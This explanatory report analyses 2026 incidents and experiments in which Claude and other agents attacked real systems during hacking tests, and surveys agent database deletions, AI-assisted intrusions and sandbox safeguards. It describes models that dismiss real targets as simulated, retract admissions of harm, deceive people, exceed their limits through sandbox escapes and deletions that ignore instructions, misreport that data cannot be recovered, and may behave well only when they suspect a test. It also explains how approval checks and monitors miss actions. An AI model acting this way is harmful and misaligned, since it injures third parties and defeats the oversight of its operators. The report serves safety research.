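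The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its reply (27% of answers) than when asked an ordinary question (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though it had learned nothing new.

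Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs of the real internet to the tool outputs. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

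A plain statement worked much better. When Anthropic added a line to the previous output saying that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A model that didn't care about strangers would presumably have ignored this line too, so biased reasoning explains the result better than pure recklessness. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to avoid real targets when the evidence left no room for another interpretation.

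The interpretability results fit this account but add little to it. Where the chain of thought described the environment as simulated, the template lens found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described the environment as simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real. They also sometimes described the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at those points, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

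### Different answers when asked and when acting

AISI did similar experiments on the run in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point in the run just before the agent submitted the code. They produced a compaction summary of the run so far and made up to 16 edits to it that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then had some copies of the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of their actions, and asked other copies questions about the maintainer.

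After about four edits, the copies answering questions said more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet the copies continuing the task attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

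Mythos 5 might have attacked in the reruns because it had noticed that they were simulated. But other copies that had read the same summary said that a real person would be harmed, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It is still possible, because the copies that answered were not the ones that acted.

This result looks worse than Anthropic's, in which one plain line stopped the upload. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, but AISI made its edits in a long summary that also described the attack already under way. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that operators would usually put limits on scope in the instructions, not in a summary.

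Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent. A human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this is some of the best evidence that the reasoning was biased and not just careless.

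Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in this experiment, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all Anthropic's.

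Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Biased reasoning can't fully explain the remaining attacks, unless it happened without appearing in the chain of thought.

### Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission

The explanation Anthropic gave in July does not fit Claude Opus 4.7 well. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it had found a real website with real users. When asked follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. Its reasons were that the site shared a name with the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise network.

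When Anthropic asked the model to spread its confidence over three explanations, it gave these averages:

- 47% that the site belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers
- 27% that somebody had built it for the exercise
- 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise

By its own estimate, the model had about a one in four chance of attacking a stranger. Yet in only 1.5% of reruns did it question, in its chain of thought, who owned the site or whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. This looks more like recklessness than a misreading of the evidence, since the model had the right information and didn't use it.

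Resampling supports this. In some reruns, Anthropic made the company look more real by adding a domain registration record showing it had been in business for years. In others, Anthropic added signs that access was forbidden, either in a banner on the company's system or in a note from the operator to the model.

| Added information | Only read pages or data | Made changes, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any contact with the company |
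|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record of a real, established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner saying access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note saying access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record made almost no difference, which makes sense because Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. The banner nearly eliminated the more intrusive actions, although the model still read pages or data in about a fifth of reruns. Evidence that the target was real, which Mythos 5 needed, may therefore do nothing for a model like Opus 4.7, which needed to know that it didn't have permission.

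The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that none of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, and 87% treated the machines the model attacked as part of the exercise. The model never questioned whether it had permission.

### The research model stopped, but rarely did so again

After its target shut down, Anthropic's internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to investigate whether it was on the real internet. The evidence included genuine security certificates, but also some replies that seemed too fast for a real connection.

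The research model still leaned towards the answer that let it continue. A separate instance judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of the real internet, but the model put only 31% in that category during the original run. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this part of the run, the model again wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, so the first mistake wasn't a fluke. Unlike Mythos 5, the research model admitted this when asked. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real.

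Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and ended its attack. In reruns of up to 10 actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If each further 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

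The company's name did matter, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced it with a fictional one. The model always stopped when the researchers began its chain of thought with a statement that the target was real. A neutral opening raised the stopping rate to 14%, so part of the effect may have come from interrupting the model's reasoning, regardless of the content.

The research model kept pursuing its task even after correctly identifying systems as real. When Anthropic replayed the model's investigation with only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, it read the evidence correctly and never attacked, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. In another test, 225 of its 300 answers ruled out proceeding against a target known to be real. It continued anyway in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that its current target was simulated or planning to do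 something more limited. A model with this habit will avoid attacking real machines only as long as it never mistakes one for a simulation.

### The false premise and the momentum of a long run

The prompts' false statement that there was no internet access probably made a simulation seem more plausible, especially to Mythos 5, which correctly believed that the exercise itself was simulated and extended that belief to everything it found outside. But the statement can't be the main cause in every case. Opus 4.7 read the same statement and still recognised a real website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was deliberate in AISI's test, yet Mythos 5 still described the people it was deceiving as "personas".

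The four incidents are more alike in what the prompts left out. Without a list of the systems in scope, each model ended up treating whatever it could reach as part of the exercise. Even this is only a partial explanation, because AISI's prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack, and Mythos 5 went outside them.

A model may also carry on mainly because it has already started. Anthropic tested this by inserting a user message into the Mythos 5 run, just before harmful actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken one turn since the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. It never stopped without a reminder. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

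Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes. The model's own activity may override the instruction, or the model may give more weight to the most recent text. Researchers could tell these apart by putting three turns of unrelated text between the reminder and the action. Either way, a single warning early in an attack would be a weak safeguard, because the runs lasted more than a thousand actions.

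This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that a clear scope in the original prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but both could be true. A limit in the original prompt affects which plan the model chooses, whereas the reminders in this experiment had to overturn a plan it was already carrying out. The experiment didn't test a limit given at the start.

### Replicating the attacks in simulations

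The incidents come from a handful of runs, too few to show how often each model would behave this way. Anthropic therefore built simulated hacking tests in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An AI system played the surrounding network, including any people the model contacted, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system.

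Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Older Claude models were mostly between 20% and 40%, and Sonnet 5 was lowest at 12%. In separate simulated tasks outside security, Mythos 5 also tried to escape its sandbox more often than either of the newer models.

In every harmful run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Both conclusions were correct, because the environment was a simulation and language models played the people. If those people wrote like language models, it would be unfair to call Mythos 5 biased for inferring that they were fake.

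This objection is strongest against the absolute rates. A model causes harm under the cover of a supposed simulation only if two things happen:

chance of harm = chance that the model decides the situation is fake × chance that it then does something harmful

A simulated test can measure the second factor reasonably well, but it can't directly measure how often a model would reach the same conclusion about a real network, because it doesn't include one. If simulated tests contain giveaways that real networks lack, 82% is too high an estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in reality. Anthropic also points out that the system running the test was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and that nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in normal use.

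The comparison between models is more reliable because all of them faced the same kind of test. The newer models concluded less often that the situation was fake, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severely harmful.

The recorded incidents also provide some evidence on the first factor, because they contain output from the real internet. Anthropic replayed the runs by Mythos 5 and the research model with other models, and asked just before the critical steps whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 did best, identifying them as real about 65% of the time in one run and 79% in the other. Mythos 5 was among the worst, at no more than about 22%. Even the best model failed to recognise real systems in a substantial minority of cases, though reading another model's reasoning may have influenced its answers.

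Järviniemi and colleagues respond more firmly to the objection, recommending that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model has said it is in a simulation. Their main reason is that, in the July incident, a model had already said the same about real people. That seems right as a rule for deciding what to investigate, but a rate measured in a simulation still doesn't predict how often models will behave badly on real systems.

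### Possible causes in training

The prompt and the length of a run don't explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than other models in the same tests. Anthropic searched the model's training for a cause and did not find a single one.

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Many of these tasks use imitation websites and programs, so Claude may have learned to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. When a fault blocked the intended solution in some training tasks, models tried things like guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one case, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket but had no credit card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox.

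This resembles what happened in the incidents, but the numbers don't fit very well with the idea that training rewarded the behaviour. It appeared in about 0.025% of all training episodes for Mythos 5. In the groups of tasks where it was concentrated, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in this training to 0.14% near the end. That rate should have risen if the training had been rewarding the behaviour. Opus 5 finished at 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5, yet did far less harm in the simulated hacking tests. Because the rate started high, Mythos 5 could still have picked up the habit at an earlier stage of training.

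Reward hacking is another possible cause. Training that rewards a model for cheating on flawed tasks may also make it more willing to ignore other limits. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such attacks, because the behaviour appeared when researchers changed the training. But one of the eight was Mythos 5, so the experiment doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stood out elsewhere. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking accounts for most of the differences between models in escaping from sandboxes.

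The best-supported explanation for Mythos 5 is that it wasn't trained to stop at legitimate obstacles. Anthropic had prepared a few tasks that such an obstacle made impossible, and a model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

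A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 for the best behaviour to 10 for the worst. The average score fell from about 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8 with the extra tasks, compared with 4.1 in the released model. The extra tasks went beyond the few that Anthropic had originally left out, so restoring only those few might have helped less.

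The experiment also measured biased reasoning, which is not the same as causing harm. The same score for several models, set beside their results in the hacking tests, shows how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4.5–4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5–4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% |

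Opus 4.7's reasoning was at least as biased as Mythos 5's by this measure, but it did severe harm about a quarter as often. Opus 5's reasoning was much less biased than Opus 4.7's, yet it did slightly more harm. Something besides biased reasoning must have made Mythos 5 so harmful. Recklessness is the obvious candidate, perhaps together with greater persistence or ability. Reducing biased reasoning would still be worthwhile, but these figures give little reason to expect it to be enough.

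### Newer models and the missing independent review

Anthropic also reran the recorded incidents with newer models, starting just before the harmful steps. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% to 85% of reruns, depending on the incident. Opus 5 was less consistent. It always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the research model was about to attack its neighbours. The much older Opus 4.6 held back there about 85% of the time. At the point where the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in only about 14% of reruns, and Opus 5 in none.

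Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result in AISI's experiment, with no attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may be because the model more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which generally led models not to attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to mean much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated.

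It matters a great deal which explanation is right. If training has made the models more careful, they should also be more careful on a real network. If they behave well because they suspect a test of their alignment, they might behave worse when nothing arouses that suspicion. A model that suspects a simulation may also become less careful, because it thinks it is in a hacking exercise where its attacks are harmless, or more careful, because it thinks somebody is checking its behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with extra training tasks gives some support to the first explanation, but it too used simulated scenarios.

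Almost all the evidence on the four Claude incidents comes from Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own test. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents or the AISI test as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, but METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

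## Do the same mistakes cause damage outside tests?

The same mistakes have caused damage outside tests. Agents doing ordinary programming work have deleted live databases because they held, or could find, credentials that gave them far more access than their tasks required. Attackers using AI have also broken into organisations through weak passwords, exposed keys and missing login checks, much as the test agents did. The best-documented accidents did less lasting harm than they could have, mainly because someone recovered the data.

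### How excess access turns a wrong guess into damage

Suppose the bakery's owner asks an agent to fix the order page on a test copy of the website. The agent gets an error from the test database, wrongly concludes that the database is corrupt, and decides to delete and rebuild it. If the agent can reach only the test copy, the owner loses a few minutes.

The same mistake could close the bakery for a day if the agent's credential also works on the real database, because the agent then only has to confuse one database with the other. A request for approval might still catch the error, and a delay before deletion would give the owner time to reverse it. Without either, the mistake takes effect immediately. The danger in this example comes from the owner creating one broad credential because it was easier than creating several narrow ones, not from a software malfunction.

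Something very similar happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the company's staging environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage website addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. A single request deleted the production database and its backups.

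The agent had instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but this one fits the events.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

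Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. Crane's complaint still seems partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, but apparently not whether it can delete things there.

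Railway already had a safeguard that could have helped, a 48-hour wait before it erased volumes that people deleted through its website. But deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway knew about this difference. In the help thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

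### A code freeze that the agent could ignore

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent evidently could still make changes during the freeze.

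The agent then told Lemkin that it was impossible to restore the earlier version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent's mistaken claim, the data could have been lost permanently. The claim may not have been a lie, since SaaStr later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic split between development and production databases. Before the split, an agent doing development work could reach live data, which was the main weakness. Replit also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode that lets users plan changes with the agent without it making any.

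### Amazon's disputed outage

The cause of a third case is less certain. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

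Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about it. According to passages from the newspaper's article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineer in this case had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

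Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Excess permissions made the change possible, but they don't explain why anyone would choose to delete a working environment, and Amazon didn't say in its published reply whether Kiro made that choice. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and one outage can't show whether an agent is more likely to do it. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for access to production systems, so it seems to have considered the missing approval important.

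The Decoder reported that several Amazon employees had confirmed a second incident, involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. It also reported that a senior employee had called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the problem was confined to an internal system.

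AI developers have had accidents with their own agents too. Anthropic's internal log includes incidents in which one agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user had not intended.

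### Approval that becomes a habit

Someone who checks every action before it happens could catch mistakes like these. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. But a user who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to study the next one, and Anthropic thinks the checks can become habitual.

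Anthropic has therefore made automatic review the default for many users. A second model checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company reports that this matched or outperformed human review on every measure it tested. Willison agreed that it was better than constant requests for approval, but noted that 11% of dangerous actions would still have got through in Anthropic's test. If an agent attempted ten such actions and the reviewer's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

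A reviewer also needs to know what an action will affect. At PocketOS, the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume. If it had asked for permission to delete a staging volume, a busy programmer might well have agreed.

### Crossing boundaries in ordinary technical work

These accidents don't show how often agents overstep in everyday work, because nobody has counted the uneventful runs. Anthropic's September assessment included a more systematic test, with simulated tasks in software engineering, in data engineering and machine learning, and in operations (deploying and running software). The agent could not finish any of the tasks without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox, so the right response was to stop and report the problem. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary. The table compares those results with the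 simulated hacking tests from the same assessment.

| Model | Tried to cross the boundary in ordinary technical work | Did severe harm in the hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate of attempts in Anthropic's own figures. Mythos 5 was therefore much less unusual in ordinary work than in the hacking tests. Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, tried to cross the boundary in more than half of its runs.

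The newer models did much better, but a model that behaved well in one setting did not reliably behave well in the other. Mythos 5.1 made no recorded attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work, yet did severe harm in a third of its hacking tests. This may be because a hacking exercise, unlike a programming task, gives a model an excuse to treat an attack as permitted.

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four real incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The sandbox results show that some of the same recklessness appears without any hacking task, but they don't contradict Anthropic's view, since trying to get past a barrier is much milder than breaking into a company.

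As in the hacking tests, the percentages are probably higher than the rates in real work, because the system running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The zero for Mythos 5.1 also needs some caution, because Anthropic writes that the model "almost never" probed the boundary. If the test had 150 runs, as the hacking test did, the true rate could still be up to about 2% by the rule of three.

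### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids one of these problems by excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them for a May 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside the companies that develop them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the cases include sandbox escapes, agents giving themselves extra permissions, and fabricated results.

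Of the 44 cases, METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 happened during real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its intended scope and deceived someone to some degree. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

No agent in the collection managed to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, the sample is biased towards incidents that left evidence, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the collection. METR acknowledged that there could be far more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported.

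The collection can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's models are worst. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that seemed most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from documents Anthropic published alongside its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have no cases among the public ones, however its agents behaved.

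### Weak passwords, tried on a large scale

An organisation that uses no agents can still be harmed if attackers use AI to find its configuration mistakes. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited vulnerabilities in the firewalls.

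The firewalls' settings files contained more credentials and descriptions of the networks behind them. In several organisations, the attacker then took the complete store of user credentials. AI services wrote much of the attacker's software and planned the attacks. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network and working credentials for it, and asked how to reach more machines.

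AWS judged the attacker's skill to be low to medium and thought that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. AWS had unusually good evidence, because the attacker had left plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. But a person was directing the attacks, so the case shows how AI can help a human attacker, not what an agent would do alone.

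### Exposed keys and missing login checks

Attackers can also act very quickly once they have a working credential. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe a November 2025 attack that their employer, the security company Sysdig, investigated. The victim had left AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the attackers took control of 19 user accounts and roles in the victim's cloud environment. They also used the victim's AI models and graphics processors.

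An attack this fast leaves defenders little time. A security team that takes half an hour to respond to an alert can interrupt an attack that lasts a day, but will be too late to stop one that takes eight minutes.

Short-lived credentials and narrow permissions could have stopped the attack at every step, without anyone having to respond. cloudmagazin (2026) pointed out that the exposed key had no short expiry time and that one component of the system had administrator rights it didn't need. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it the next day, but an attacker who finds it immediately still has more than enough time for an eight-minute attack. Narrow permissions help in both cases.

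Two later attacks also relied on stolen credentials. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a vulnerability in a programming notebook. An AI agent then used cloud credentials taken from the machine to explore the victim's systems. The whole attack took less than an hour. In the other attack, which Google investigated, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), they also solved technical problems and changed network addresses without a human operator.

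Google said in the same September report that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks against real targets. That statement is consistent with both cases if people chose the victims and arranged the initial break-in. It does not cover the 2026 test incidents, in which agents attacked real organisations without a criminal directing them.

METR lost about $600,000 worth of AI usage through a missing login check. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got an agent to reveal the key it used to pay for AI models. The attacker then spent METR's credits for three weeks.

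Agents made this mistake more damaging in two ways. An ordinary web page with no login might have exposed some text, but this one gave a stranger control of an agent that held a valuable key. The theft was also hard to notice because METR's own agents normally use large amounts of computing. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill drew attention to the theft, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. But the key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

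Attackers also look for exposed keys because AI services are valuable. SiliconANGLE reported that an attacker used an exposed GitHub token in April to rent powerful graphics processors at the victim's expense. The security company Sophos (2026) found that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, within 36 hours of the flaw becoming public. It also found that they searched for keys to AI services.

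### How much AI adds to the cost

AI can raise the expected damage from a mistake by making attackers more likely to find it. Suppose a firewall with a weak password stays online for 30 days before its owner notices. If the chance that a capable attacker tries the password is 1% per day, the chance of a break-in over the month is about 26%. If AI makes attacks easier and the daily chance rises to 5%, the monthly chance rises to about 79%, even though the password is no weaker and each break-in could do the same damage as before.

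Nobody has measured how much AI has increased these attacks. Attackers scanned the internet for weak passwords and exposed keys long before language models existed, and none of these cases can be compared with a matching attack carried out without AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as moving towards an industrial scale, but Sophos said that AI assistance frequently leaves no visible trace, so security companies probably undercount such attacks. Investigators are also more likely to publicise a dramatic eight-minute attack than one that failed.

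### What basic security still stops

The firewall attacks are also good evidence that ordinary precautions work. According to the attacker's notes, attempts against software with current security updates and against closed network ports repeatedly failed. AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods and moved on to easier targets. In one confirmed break-in, the attacker concluded that the victim's most important systems were well protected.

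That attacker was limited partly by skill, and AWS noted that they struggled to adapt whenever conditions differed from the AI's plan. A current agent may adapt better. In AISI tests, GPT-6 Astra designed experiments and repaired its own tools, which suggests that AI-assisted attacks won't always end after the first failure. Basic security would still close the easiest routes, but defenders can't assume that an attacker will always leave once those are closed.

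METR had a second near miss in May 2026, when attackers relied heavily on agents to probe its public systems. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, and a bug could have given outsiders access to unpublished test data. That database also mistakenly held some records from private models. The attackers tested the exposed service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

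The attackers' agents missed the mistake, but an independent security researcher found and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR had taken the service offline when it first learned of the attackers, but its first round of checks didn't catch the mistake, and it put the service back online a few days later.

Defenders can use agents to look for such mistakes too, and they have an advantage because a company can give its agent a copy of its settings, while an attacker has to discover them. When AISI searched its own cloud platform, the computing was cheap, although staff also spent two weeks on the work. AI can also speed up investigations after an attack has begun. Sophos found that models had cut hours of investigation to minutes for familiar types of attack, but that defenders still needed separate systems to detect the suspicious behaviour.

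## What would have prevented these incidents?

Closing the internet connection would have stopped the break-ins from Irregular's tests and kept AISI's agents away from strangers. OpenAI had already closed the direct connection, but its agents got out through a package service. Other safeguards matter because a connection that should be closed will sometimes be open. Some act before a run starts, some through the agent's instructions, and some while the agent is working.

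### Closing the connection and checking it

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. Under these rules, tests run by default in a sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. A forgotten setting then leaves the sandbox closed, whereas if access were open by default, testers would have to list every route to block, and any they missed would stay open.

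Testers must also verify the configuration before every evaluation. A single check at the start of a project isn't enough because, as OpenAI points out, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

A person checking a sandbox can only try the escape routes they think of. Anthropic therefore wants the model to look for ways out before the test begins. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

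The trial needs many attempts. If an agent finds a way out in 1 attempt in 1,000, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But an agent that is looking for a way out should find one more often than an agent doing another task, so attempts in a trial are more informative than the same number of ordinary runs.

OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory from this environment.

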